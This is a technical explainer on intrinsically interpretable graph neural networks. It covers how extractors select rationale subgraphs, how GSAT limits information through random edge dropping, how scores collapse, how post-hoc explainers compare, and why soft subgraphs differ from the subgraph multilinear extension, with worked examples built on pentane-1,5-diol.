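# Rationale subgraphs in intrinsically interpretable graph neural networks, and how spurious correlations corrupt them

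## How a graph neural network can show the evidence for its prediction

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. A molecule can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and social networks and power grids can also be represented as graphs. A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. One common task is graph classification, where the GNN predicts a single label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule dissolves in water. An ordinary GNN returns only the label, so a chemist who wants to know which atoms led to the prediction has to find out another way.

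Intrinsically interpretable GNNs are designed to show the evidence for their predictions. Such a network first selects part of the input graph, called the rationale, and then predicts from that part alone, so the rationale is a candidate reason for the prediction. The network can select the wrong part, often because of a spurious correlation, in which something irrelevant happened to accompany the label in the training data.

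### From a molecule to a label

Pentane-1,5-diol is a chain of five carbon atoms with a hydroxy group (–OH) at each end. It mixes freely with water, largely because of those two groups. Without its hydrogens, which chemists often leave out, the molecule is a row of seven nodes, O–C–C–C–C–C–O, joined by six edges. Each node also has a list of numbers, called its features. Here one number is enough, 1 for oxygen and 0 for carbon. Heptane, which hardly dissolves in water, has the same row of seven nodes and six edges, but every node is carbon. The label therefore depends on features and structure together.

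GNNs combine the two by message passing, which *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) put into a general form. In each round, every node $v$ adds up messages from its neighbours $N(v)$ and uses the total to update itself:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = U\Big(h_v,\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u, e_{uv})\Big)$$

The representation $h_v$ is a list of numbers that starts as the node's features. The edge's features, such as the type of bond, are in $e_{uv}$. Training determines the message function $M$ and the update function $U$, which can differ from round to round.

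In the simplest case, the message is the neighbour's current number, and the update adds it to the node's own. The diol's numbers start as 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. They become 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 after one round and 2, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 2 after two. Information travels one bond per round, so the oxygens don't affect the middle carbon until the third. A readout function then combines all the node representations into one for the whole graph, usually by a sum or a mean, and a last layer turns that into a label. Here the sum is 10 for the diol and 0 for heptane, which is enough to tell them apart. But the 10 doesn't indicate which bonds the information passed along. A real network has many numbers per node and non-linear functions at every step, which makes the contributions much harder to separate.

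### Extractor and classifier

The intrinsic design puts a selection step in front of the prediction. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, write it in one line:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

The extractor $e$ maps the graph $G$ to a subgraph called the rationale, from which the classifier $g$ predicts the label. The rest of the graph is the complement. Training adjusts the extractor and classifier together using only graphs and their labels, with no annotations showing which edges belong in the rationale.

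In practice the extractor gives each edge a score between 0 and 1. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) runs a GNN over the whole graph, takes the dot product of the representations of an edge's two end nodes, and maps the result into that range. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) feeds the two representations to a small neural network instead. In both methods, message passing has already mixed information from elsewhere in the graph into the node representations, so an edge's score depends on more than that edge and can carry information about parts of the graph that the rationale omits.

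Suppose chemists have marked the diol's two carbon–oxygen bonds, which attach the hydroxy groups, as the true rationale, and an extractor has scored the molecule's six bonds as follows.

| Bond (atoms numbered along the chain) | Score | In the true rationale? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (O–C) | 0.9 | yes |
| 2–3 (C–C) | 0.7 | no |
| 3–4 (C–C) | 0.2 | no |
| 4–5 (C–C) | 0.1 | no |
| 5–6 (C–C) | 0.3 | no |
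| 6–7 (C–O) | 0.4 | yes |

Soft selection keeps every edge and scales its messages by the score, so messages along bond 4–5 still pass at a tenth of their strength. Hard selection either keeps an edge or drops it. A threshold of 0.5 keeps bonds 1–2 and 2–3 but misses the second hydroxy group. Top-k selection with k = 3 keeps both hydroxy bonds and one bond that does not belong in the rationale. A threshold lets the size of the rationale vary from graph to graph, whereas top-k fixes it in advance. Wu and colleagues fix the proportion of edges to keep, for example 40%.

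A hard rationale is easier to read but difficult to train, because moving a score from 0.40 to 0.41 usually leaves the selected set unchanged and gives gradient descent a gradient of zero. During training, Miao and colleagues sample edges at random according to their scores, with an approximation that lets gradients pass through the sampling step. For display, they rank the edges and show only the top ones, so the subgraph on the screen is a reduced version of what the classifier used.

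In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) studied several common objectives for training the extractor. They proved that if the model classifies perfectly and its selection is fully hard, the objective is at its minimum exactly when each rationale is the smallest subgraph that still yields the same prediction. This could be a problem for the diol. If one hydroxy group is enough for the label "soluble", the smallest subgraph leaves out the other.

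### Explanations from outside the model

The older, post-hoc approach explains a GNN after it has been trained. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) is the standard example. It takes a trained network and one of its predictions and gives every edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. It then tunes these weights so that the masked graph still produces the prediction, with a penalty on large masks, and finally removes weights below a threshold. The method works on almost any GNN and does not reduce accuracy, because the network's own parameters never change. However, the network was trained on whole graphs and now has to classify fragments, which Miao and colleagues argue makes post-hoc explanations suboptimal. In the intrinsic design, an extractor selects the subgraph as a necessary step in computing the prediction.

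Graph attention networks (GATs) already learn edge weights that set how much a node takes from each neighbour. Ying and colleagues objected to reading these weights as importance because they are the same whichever node's prediction one wants to explain. Miao and colleagues added that a GAT learns several weights per edge, with no obvious way to combine them.

Researchers usually averaged an edge's attention weights over layers. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that this average ignores how later layers reweight what crossed the edge earlier. In the paper's example, an edge has weight 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, so the average is 0.575. But whatever crossed the edge in the first layer is multiplied by 0.25 in the second, so it contributes only 0.225 to the output. Adding the 0.25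 from the second layer gives 0.475. The paper's method computes this sum over every path to the output.

To test it, they weakened one edge at a time and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. On Cora, a network of citations between papers, the averaged attention weights of a two-layer GAT had a correlation of 0.18 with that fall, while the corrected weights had a correlation of 0.85. Much of the fault therefore lay in how people had read the weights. The correction did not carry over well to GATv2, a later variant, where the correlation was only 0.10. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) still lists reading attention as importance among the disputed practices.

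### Origins in text and feature selection

The select-then-predict design came to graphs from work on text. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together on beer reviews: a generator that picked words from the review, and an encoder that predicted the rating from those words alone. For a beer's appearance, the selected words might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The training loss penalized each selected word and each switch between selected and unselected words, which pushed the generator towards short, unbroken phrases. Although the generator never received an example of a correct rationale, 96% of the words it chose for appearance fell in sentences that human annotators had assigned to that topic, against 81% for an attention model that selected about as many words.

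Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, gave selection a more general footing. Their selector picks, for each input separately, the k features that carry the most information about the output of a given model. Strictly speaking that makes it a post-hoc explainer, but the objective passed into intrinsic designs. It rests on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

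$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The fraction compares how often $x$ and $y$ occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose half the molecules in a collection are soluble and half contain a hydroxy group. If the group occurs in exactly the soluble molecules, the mutual information is 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2). If the group and solubility are unrelated, it is 0. If 90% of the soluble molecules contain the group and 90% of the insoluble ones lack it, it is about 0.53. The formula does not take into account why the two are correlated, so a spurious correlation of the same strength also scores 0.53.

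*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) states the goal as finding the subgraph $S$ that maximises the mutual information $I(S;Y)$, subject to a limit on either its size or the information it keeps about the whole graph. Without a limit, the whole graph would always be a solution.

Rationales are harder to search for in graphs than in text. *TopInG* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rationale in text is typically one contiguous span. A 30-word sentence has only 465 such spans. A graph with 30 edges has over a billion subsets of edges, and no reading order to rule most of them out. Considering only connected subgraphs would narrow the search, but it could not select just the diol's two hydroxy groups, which are at opposite ends of the chain. Fixing the size is also risky because rationales vary in size. Among the groups that make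 a molecule insoluble, Miao and colleagues list both a single chlorine atom and a cluster of ten carbons. The fixed-size selection of Chen and colleagues also assumes that every input has the same features in the same places, but the third edge of one molecule has no particular counterpart in the next.

### Three questions about one graph

Wu and colleagues built artificial graphs that help separate three easily confused questions. Each graph has a motif (a cycle, a "house" or a "crane") attached to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The motif alone determines the label. In a heavily biased version of the training data, however, 90% of the houses are attached to trees, and each of the other motifs is usually paired with its own base.

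In a graph made of a house-shaped part attached to a tree, the house determines the label. We can be sure of this only because Wu and colleagues made the graphs.

The model may well have used the tree base to make its prediction, since a model that uses only the base classifies 90% of the training graphs correctly. Such a model classifies only about a third of the test graphs correctly, because their motifs and bases are paired at random.

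Suppose a model used the tree to make its prediction. An explanation that highlights the tree is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model used. It is wrong about the world, but it is useful because anyone who looks at it can spot the model's mistake. An explanation that highlights the house instead is plausible, meaning that it matches the true rationale, but it hides the mistake. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce such explanations, which came very close to the human-defined ones while the models also relied on attributes that the explanations left out. The loophole in the scores makes this possible even though the classifier in $f(G) = g(e(G))$ receives only the rationale.

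### Scoring an explanation against the true rationale

The two usual scores compare the explanation with the true rationale, so they measure plausibility and don't measure what the model used. Explanation AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen edge of the true rationale scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge, with ties counting half. The diol has two true edges and four others, so there are eight pairs. Bond 1–2, at 0.9, scores higher than all four others. Bond 6–7, at 0.4, scores higher than three of them but lower than bond 2–3. The true edge therefore scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, which gives an explanation AUC of 87.5%. Random scores would average 50%.

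Precision at 5 is the share of the five highest-scoring edges that belong to the true rationale. In the diol, the top five are all the bonds except 4–5, and two of them are in the true rationale, so precision at 5 is 40%. This is the highest possible score for the diol, because its true rationale has only two edges. A house motif has six edges, so an extractor can reach 100% on it. Precision at 5 also ignores the order within the top five. If the diol's two true bonds had ranked fourth and fifth, precision at 5 would still be 40%, but the explanation AUC would drop to 25%.

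## Selecting the rationale by limiting information

The simplest way to choose a rationale is to keep the best k edges, but this fails when rationales differ in size. In the solubility example from Miao and colleagues, one insoluble group is a chlorine atom attached by a single bond. The other is a group of ten carbons, which needs at least nine bonds to connect its atoms and one more to attach it to the molecule. With k = 1, the extractor can find the chlorine but gets at most a tenth of the carbon group. With k = 10, it can cover the carbon group, but in the chlorine molecule it has to add nine bonds unrelated to the label. Keeping a fixed proportion of the edges doesn't help, because a single atom can determine a large molecule's label.

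Miao and colleagues therefore limit the information in the rationale without constraining its size. Their method, Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), does this by randomly dropping edges during training.

### The graph information bottleneck

The graph information bottleneck states the goal as

$$\max_{G_S}\ I(G_S;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(G_S;G)\le\gamma$$

Here $G_S$ is the selected subgraph, $G$ is the whole graph, $Y$ is the label, and $\gamma$ is the maximum information $G_S$ may contain about $G$.

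Random dropping lowers $I(G_S;G)$ without fixing how many edges are kept. If an edge occurs in half of all graphs and the extractor always keeps it, its presence or absence in $G_S$ gives 1 bit of information about $G$. If the extractor keeps it only 70% of the time, its absence could also mean that the extractor dropped it, and the information falls to about 0.49 bits. GSAT starts with this kind of noise on every edge, and training removes it where it hurts prediction.

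### From the bottleneck to a trainable loss

The first step is to turn the constraint into a penalty with weight $\beta$, so that training minimises $-I(G_S;Y)+\beta I(G_S;G)$. Both terms involve unknown probabilities, so GSAT replaces each with a bound that a network can compute.

The label term is, by definition,

$$I(G_S;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(Y\mid G_S)}{P(Y)}\right]$$

The true probability of the label given the subgraph is unknown, so the classifier's estimate $P_\theta(Y\mid G_S)$ takes its place. A wrong estimate can only lower the average. The shortfall is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is never negative. This gives

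$$I(G_S;Y)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(Y\mid G_S)\right]+H(Y)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the graph, and training can't change it. The remaining term is the ordinary classification loss with its sign reversed.

The other term is

$$I(G_S;G)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P_\phi(G_S\mid G)}{P(G_S)}\right]$$

The numerator is the probability that the extractor selects $G_S$ from this particular graph. The denominator is the probability of getting $G_S$ from any graph at all, which would require a sum over every possible graph. GSAT puts a simple fixed distribution $Q(G_S)$ in its place, and this time the error can only make the result larger:

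$$I(G_S;G)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_G\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\phi(G_S\mid G)\,\|\,Q(G_S)\big)\right]$$

Together the two bounds give a loss that, apart from the constant $H(Y)$, is never lower than the original objective. Pushing it down therefore pushes down a ceiling on that objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(Y\mid G_S)\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\phi(G_S\mid G)\,\|\,Q(G_S)\big)\right]$$

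It remains to choose the two distributions. The extractor treats each edge as a separate coin toss, or Bernoulli variable, which keeps edge $uv$ with a probability equal to its score $p_{uv}$. A graph with 30 edges then needs 30 scores and not a probability for each of its billion subsets. The price is that independent tosses can't express a choice such as "one of these two edges but not both". The fixed distribution $Q$ tosses the same coin for every edge, with a constant probability $r$. Apart from a constant, the KL term is then a sum over edges, to which an edge with score $p$ contributes

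$$c(p)=(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}+p\log\frac{p}{r}$$

On molecules, Miao and colleagues score atoms instead of bonds and keep a bond only when both of its atoms survive the toss.

Like hard selection, a coin toss has no useful gradient. The Gumbel-softmax trick moves the randomness into a separate number $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and computes

$$\alpha=\sigma\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

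When the temperature $\tau$ is close to 0, $\alpha$ is almost always near 0 or 1, as in a real coin toss. GSAT uses $\tau=1$, which gives many values in between. With a score of 0.7, a draw of $u=0.4$ gives $\alpha\approx0.61$ and a draw of $u=0.1$ gives about 0.21. For any given draw, $\alpha$ changes smoothly with the score, so gradient descent can adjust the score. The classifier multiplies the edge's messages by $\alpha$, so a "dropped" edge is often only weakened. The official code, Graph-COM's *Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT)*, computes the penalty from the sampled $\alpha$ rather than $p$, which seemed to make the method less sensitive to its settings.

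### What a score costs, and why useful edges rise above r

With $r=0.7$, the penalty is zero for an edge with a score of 0.7, about 0.20 nats for a score of 0.95, and about 0.53 nats for a score of 0.2 (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). An edge that is certain to be removed, with a score of 0, has a penalty of 1.20 nats, while one that is certain to be included, with a score of 1, has a penalty of only 0.36. The penalty therefore does not favour small rationales. For pentane-1,5-diol, the six bond scores in the earlier table would give a total penalty of 1.98 nats. Scores of 0.95 for the two hydroxy bonds and 0.7 for the other four would reduce the total to 0.40 and still rank every bond in the true rationale above the rest.

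The classification loss supplies the opposing force. At a score of 0.7 the extractor drops an important edge 30% of the time, and the classifier then tends to get the label wrong. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the average classification loss is higher without the edge than with it. With true coin tosses, raising the score by a small amount lowers the expected loss by $\Delta$ times that amount. Setting this gain equal to the slope of the penalty gives the score at which the two forces balance:

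$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{r}{1-r}+\frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

An edge that makes no difference to the prediction has $\Delta=0$ and stays at $r$. An edge that helps rises above $r$, and one that misleads the classifier sinks below it. (The formula assumes that every score can move freely. In practice one network computes them all, so edges that look alike to it get similar scores.)

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99% when its input includes a certain bond and 50% when it doesn't. Then $\Delta$ is about 0.68. Miao and colleagues set $\beta$ to one divided by the number of edges, which is 1/6 for a molecule with six bonds. With that value, the bond's score settles at about 0.99. It would settle at 0.82 with $\beta=1$ and at 0.71 with $\beta=10$, which is hardly different from the 0.7 of a useless bond.

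Duplicate evidence also lowers the scores. If either of two bonds is enough for the label, each matters only when the extractor drops the other, and with $\beta=1/6$ both scores settle at about 0.83. This is still above $r$, so noise favors marking both of the diol's hydroxy groups, although the smallest sufficient subgraph would include only one.

Experiments without the noise support this account. Miao and colleagues used the artificial graphs of Wu and colleagues, in a version where half the motifs are attached to their usual base. With GIN, a standard GNN, as the backbone, GSAT reached an explanation AUC of 79.8%, compared with 66.0% without the penalty. With the penalty but no random sampling, so that the scores acted as fixed weights, the AUC fell to 59.6%, lower than the 63.4% with neither. This is likely because a fixed weight of 0.7 hides no information, since the classifier can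 scale the messages back up. The penalty therefore pulls scores towards $r$, and little pulls them away. The effect depends heavily on the backbone, though, and with PNA, a more expressive GNN, the four results ranged only from 78.7% to 83.3%.

Miao and colleagues also replaced the penalty with one on the sum of the scores, a common way to encourage small rationales. The explanations were worse, even after a search for the best weight. Values of $r$ near 0 also often gave worse or less stable results, and the best values were usually between 0.5 and 0.9.

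### When the scores collapse

The same balance can leave every edge's score at $r$. The penalty is then zero, and the classifier works from a random 70% of the graph, which may be enough if the evidence for the label is widely spread. But the explanation is empty because all the edges tie, so explanation AUC is exactly 50%. Xin and colleagues warn that GSAT's scores can collapse in this way without careful tuning.

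A large $\beta$ is one cause, as in the example above. Another is a classifier that has not yet learned to use the important edges, since $\Delta$ is then close to zero for all of them. GSAT's training schedule helps with this second cause by starting $r$ at 0.9 and lowering it by 0.1 every ten epochs (passes through the training data) until it reaches its final value, usually 0.7 but 0.5 on some datasets. The classifier therefore gets most of the graph while it is learning the task.

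Scores can also bunch around $r$ without becoming equal. *i-WiViG* (Obadic, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) represented photographs as graphs whose nodes are small windows of the image. On SUN397, a dataset of scene photographs, GSAT's edge scores clustered closely around 0.5. Their order may still be informative, and explanation AUC depends only on order, but the scores no longer separate a rationale from its complement. Figures can hide this. Miao and colleagues rescaled each graph's scores for their figures so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, which would show scores between 0.69 and 0.71 in full contrast.

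Azzolin and colleagues (2025) point out that the penalty can be too weak as well as too strong. With a weight of zero, a model can predict correctly and still give uninformative explanations, while too high a weight gives compact explanations that are useless because the model no longer predicts well. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, measured this loss of accuracy on SMGNN, a method that penalises the sum of the scores. Its accuracy on a simple artificial dataset was 95–97% under weak penalties, but fell to about 93% at a weight of 0.5 and to 81% at a weight of 1.

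Users of SMGNN can therefore detect a collapse from a drop in accuracy. With GSAT, accuracy may not drop, because a collapsed model still receives most of the graph. Graph-COM recommends trying $r$ at 0.5 and 0.7 and the penalty's coefficient at 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and choosing the values that give the best classification performance on validation data. This rule is sensible when the true rationale is unknown, but it can't reliably detect a collapse that leaves accuracy intact.

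### Why a post-hoc explainer might stop short

Miao and colleagues use the bottleneck to argue against post-hoc explainers as well. Such methods start from a network $f_\theta$ that has learned to predict from whole graphs, with no limit on information:

$$\tilde\theta=\arg\max_\theta I(f_\theta(G);Y)$$

They then freeze the network and look for an extractor $g_\phi$ whose subgraphs preserve its predictions, within a permitted set $\Omega$ such as subgraphs of a certain size:

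$$\tilde\phi=\arg\max_\phi I(f_{\tilde\theta}(g_\phi(G));Y),\qquad g_\phi(G)\in\Omega$$

Miao and colleagues describe this as a one-step projection. The network begins at the best point in an unrestricted space, and the explainer moves it once, to the point in a restricted space where prediction worsens least. The restricted space may contain a better combination of extractor and classifier, but finding it would require changing the classifier too.

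The frozen network may give an uncertain prediction for two isolated hydroxy groups, and this uncertainty then steers the explainer away from the right subgraph. If the explainer searches more thoroughly, it can find fragments that happen to produce the right training labels but have no real connection with them.

Miao and colleagues looked for both problems on two datasets. In BA-2Motifs, each graph is a random base with either a house or a five-node cycle attached, and the attached motif determines the label. Mutag consists of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations, and its true rationales are the NO₂ and NH₂ groups. They ran each method with ten random seeds and trained a separate network for each run of a post-hoc explainer. The networks reached about 100% accuracy on BA-2Motifs and 90% on Mutag. Besides GNNExplainer, they tested PGExplainer and GraphMask, two post-hoc methods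 that learn one extractor for many graphs.

| Method | Explanation AUC on BA-2Motifs (%) | Explanation AUC on Mutag (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.4 ± 3.3 | 62.0 ± 5.5 |
| PGExplainer | 84.6 ± 9.1 | 60.9 ± 17.1 |
| GraphMask | 92.5 ± 8.1 | 62.2 ± 9.0 |
| GSAT | 98.7 ± 0.6 | 99.6 ± 0.5 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over the seeds. PGExplainer's standard deviation of 17 points on Mutag means that two equally accurate networks could yield very different explanations. GNNExplainer's training loss on BA-2Motifs stayed high, as one would expect if the frozen network could not classify the fragments reliably. The second problem appeared on Mutag, where PGExplainer and GraphMask produced good explanations in the first five to ten epochs, while their training loss was still large. As the loss fell, the explanations got much worse. A user without the true rationales could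 not tell when to stop training.

The comparison somewhat favors GSAT over the post-hoc methods. Miao and colleagues took GSAT's results from the epoch with the best validation performance but those of the post-hoc methods from the last epoch, after the decline on Mutag. PGExplainer's original results, from one selected network, were 92.6% on BA-2Motifs and 87.3% on Mutag. GSAT is still ahead of those, but its lead on Mutag shrinks from 39 points to 12. A one-step projection can also give a good explanation. When Xin and colleagues tested MAGE, a post-hoc method from 2024, it reached 99.6% on Mutag against 99.4% for GSAT, but only 79.8% on BA-2Motifs against 98.9%.

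Researchers also disagree about the purpose of an explanation. An explainer that faithfully shows a network's reliance on spurious correlations will have a poor explanation AUC. Graph-COM accepts that post-hoc methods are good at checking which features a model is sensitive to, but objects to using them to find patterns in the data. GSAT can start from an existing network, but it retrains that network along with the extractor, so the explanation describes the new model and may be of little use to someone who has to account for the old one.

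### An earlier bottleneck for subgraphs

GSAT was not the first method to select subgraphs by limiting information. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, had already set out to maximise $I(Y;G_S)-\beta I(G;G_S)$. They handled the label term in the same way, with a classification loss. For the other term they considered a fixed distribution like GSAT's $Q$, but rejected it because they saw no reasonable choice for a distribution over subgraphs. They estimated the information from examples instead, using the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

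$$I(G;G_S)=\sup_f\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[f(G,G_S)\big]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{f(G,G_S)}\big]$$

The function $f$ is an extra network that takes a graph and a subgraph. It is trained to output high values when the subgraph comes from that graph and low values when it comes from another. The easier these cases are to tell apart, the more information the subgraphs contain about their source graphs. The extra network is updated several times before each update of the extractor, to keep the estimate of this information current.

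The extractor gives every node a probability of belonging to the subgraph. Yu and colleagues found that poor initialisation could leave these probabilities nearly equal, which made training unstable. They added a loss that pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1 and encourages neighbouring nodes to be either both in the subgraph or both outside it. The loss favours compact rationales, so it suits a single functional group better than several scattered ones.

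The lack of random dropping matters more. Mutual information can be written as $I(G_S;G)=H(G_S)-H(G_S\mid G)$, where the last term is the uncertainty about the selection once the graph is known. That term is zero if the extractor always selects the same subgraph from a given graph. Reducing the information then requires reducing $H(G_S)$, the variety of the subgraphs, and Miao and colleagues argue that this favours small subgraphs because there are fewer of them. GSAT can instead keep a large subgraph and raise $H(G_S\mid G)$ by adding noise.

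In tests by Miao and colleagues, the method of Yu and colleagues averaged 91.0% explanation AUC on Mutag and 86.1% on BA-2Motifs, but the standard deviation on BA-2Motifs was 28.4 points over five seeds. On ogbg-molhiv, a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, 100 epochs took about 150 hours, compared with about 15 minutes for GSAT. This limited how thoroughly Miao and colleagues could tune the method, so its results might improve with more tuning.

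### GSAT in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) grouped both methods with LRI, a successor to GSAT that can also add Gaussian noise, in a family of information-constrained models. GSAT has since become the family's usual representative. Tai and colleagues (2026) chose it for that role, alongside one method from each of three other families. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) used it as one of three test models. On images of handwritten digits converted to graphs, it correctly picked out the digit. On graphs made from sentences, it classified 84% of test examples correctly but returned the entire graph as the explanation.

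Several newer methods keep GSAT's way of scoring or sampling edges but replace the pull towards $r$. Xin and colleagues use a distribution with peaks at 0.25 and 0.75, so the scores tend to separate into two groups. Obadic and colleagues add a term $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for each edge, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, and a second term that controls how many edges remain. Both changes address the bunching, but they assume more than GSAT does about the shape of the rationale. The first assumes two distinct groups of edges, and the second explicitly aims for a sparse subgraph.

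Other work keeps the loss unchanged and corrects the scores after training. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* feeds the scores back into the extractor and multiplies the old scores by the new ones. Tai and colleagues run the extractor a second time and lower the scores that change between runs, which adds only about 4–6% to the computation.

None of these corrections alters what $r$ means for the edges outside the rationale. For most models, a fully decided extractor would give every edge a score of 0 or 1. For GSAT, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) define it as one that gives scores of $r$ or 1, because $r$ is where the penalty leaves an irrelevant edge. With $r=0.7$, the messages of such an edge still reach the classifier at 70% of their strength, so the prediction comes from a weighted version of the whole graph. How such weighted graphs relate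 to the actual subgraphs they stand for is the subject of Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*

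## What soft edge scores leave out

In GSAT, an edge's score is the probability of keeping that edge, so the scores together give every possible subgraph a probability. With the scores in the earlier table, pentane-1,5-diol keeps both of its hydroxy bonds in 36% of draws (0.9 × 0.4), exactly one in 58% and neither in 6%. A classifier that predicts "soluble" only when it receives at least two hydroxy bonds would therefore do so in 36% of draws.

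Most models skip this average and give the classifier a single graph, the soft subgraph, in which each edge is weighted by its score. In the diol's soft subgraph, the weights of the hydroxy bonds add up to only 1.3, so the same classifier always predicts "insoluble". Chen and colleagues (2024) identified this mismatch and argued that it makes explanations worse. The design is still common. In 2026, *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* described multiplying the graph by its scores as part of the architecture most studies follow.

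### The subgraph multilinear extension

The average that the prediction should equal is

$$F(p;G)=\sum_{G_S\subseteq G} g(G_S)\prod_{uv\in G_S}p_{uv}\prod_{uv\notin G_S}(1-p_{uv})=\mathbb{E}\left[g(G_S)\right]$$

Here $g$ is the classifier, $p_{uv}$ is the score of edge $uv$, and the two products together give the probability of drawing exactly the subgraph $G_S$. Chen and colleagues call $F$ the subgraph multilinear extension. It extends $g$ because it agrees with $g$ when every score is 0 or 1 and is also defined for scores in between. It is multilinear because it is linear in each score when the others stay fixed.

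Each edge is either in or out, so a graph with $m$ edges has $2^m$ subgraphs. An exact calculation has to run the classifier on all of them, because its output for one subgraph generally can't be inferred from its output for another. For the diol's six bonds, that takes 64 runs, compared with one for the soft subgraph.

GSAT's random sampling doesn't remove the mismatch, because the sampled edges still have fractional weights, and after training the scores themselves become the weights.

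### When one averaged graph is enough

The shortcut replaces $\mathbb{E}[g(G_S)]$ with $g(\mathbb{E}[G_S])$. The two are equal for a linear classifier, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. No other kind of classifier makes them equal for every distribution over subgraphs.

A GNN with more than one layer of message passing is not linear in its edges, even if every function inside it is linear. With $k$ layers, such a network computes

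$$\rho(\hat{A}^k X W)$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the table of edge scores, $X$ contains the node features, $W$ contains the learned weights, and $\rho$ pools the nodes into one output. Multiplying $\hat{A}$ by itself $k$ times adds up all the walks of $k$ steps through the graph, and the weight of each walk is the product of the scores along it.

A walk that goes out along an edge and comes straight back uses that edge twice. If the edge has a score of 0.5, it is present in half of the draws, where the walk has a weight of 1, and absent in the other half, where the weight is 0. The true average is therefore 0.5, but the soft subgraph multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and gives the walk a weight of 0.25. For a score of $p$, the gap is $p-p^2$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5. GSAT's penalty leaves irrelevant edges at $r$, usually 0.5 or 0.7, where the gap is 0.25 or 0.21, so many edges tend to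 have scores close to where the soft subgraph is least accurate.

A walk over two different edges has no such gap. If both edges have a score of 0.5 and the coin tosses are independent, both edges are present in a quarter of the draws, and the soft subgraph also gives 0.25. Linearity is therefore stricter than necessary for independent edges, since the shortcut is exact as long as no product contains the same score twice. A network with two or more layers fails even this condition, because a message can return along the edge it has just crossed. The proof by Chen and colleagues raises each score to the power $k$ separately, as if every walk went back and forth along a single edge, which exaggerates the gap but leaves the conclusion valid.

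The gap between the output for the soft subgraph and the average output over all possible subgraphs can be small. The simple two-round network from the first section gives the whole diol molecule a total of 10. With the scores in the table, it gives the soft subgraph 6.32, while the average over all 64 subgraphs is 6.65. Non-linear steps can widen this gap, as in the classifier that predicted "insoluble" every time.

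Chen and colleagues also measured the gap for GSAT with one to five layers on BA-2Motifs and Mutag, using both GIN and a linear GNN. The gap grew as they added layers.

### Counterfactual fidelity

The extractor learns from the classifier's loss, so errors in the average could also lead it to score the wrong edges highly. To look for this, Chen and colleagues introduced a measure called counterfactual fidelity. Take any two graphs $G$ and $\tilde{G}$ whose true label distributions differ by at least $\delta$. A model $f$ has $(\delta,\epsilon)$-counterfactual fidelity if its predictions for them always differ by at least $\epsilon\delta$:

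$$d\big(P(Y\mid G),P(Y\mid\tilde{G})\big)\ge\delta\ \Rightarrow\ d\big(P_f(Y\mid G),P_f(Y\mid\tilde{G})\big)\ge\epsilon\delta$$

Chen and colleagues proved that a model which approximates the multilinear extension to within $\epsilon$ has $(\delta,1-2\epsilon/\delta)$-counterfactual fidelity. However, they define a good approximation by comparing the model's predictions with the true label distribution, so any sufficiently accurate classifier would satisfy the theorem, including one that selects no subgraph.

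Nobody can check every pair of graphs, so researchers instead replace a trained model's edge scores with random ones that have a similar mean and spread, and measure how far the prediction moves. They use total variation distance, which is 0.39 if the probability of one of two classes falls from 99% to 60%, and average it over many random replacements. A high average means that the prediction depends on which edges have the high scores.

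On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT's counterfactual fidelity was two to three times lower than that of a simulated multilinear extension, which averages the predictions for 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. With other distance measures, the gap grew to as much as tenfold. Using 100 subgraphs was not consistently better than using 10.

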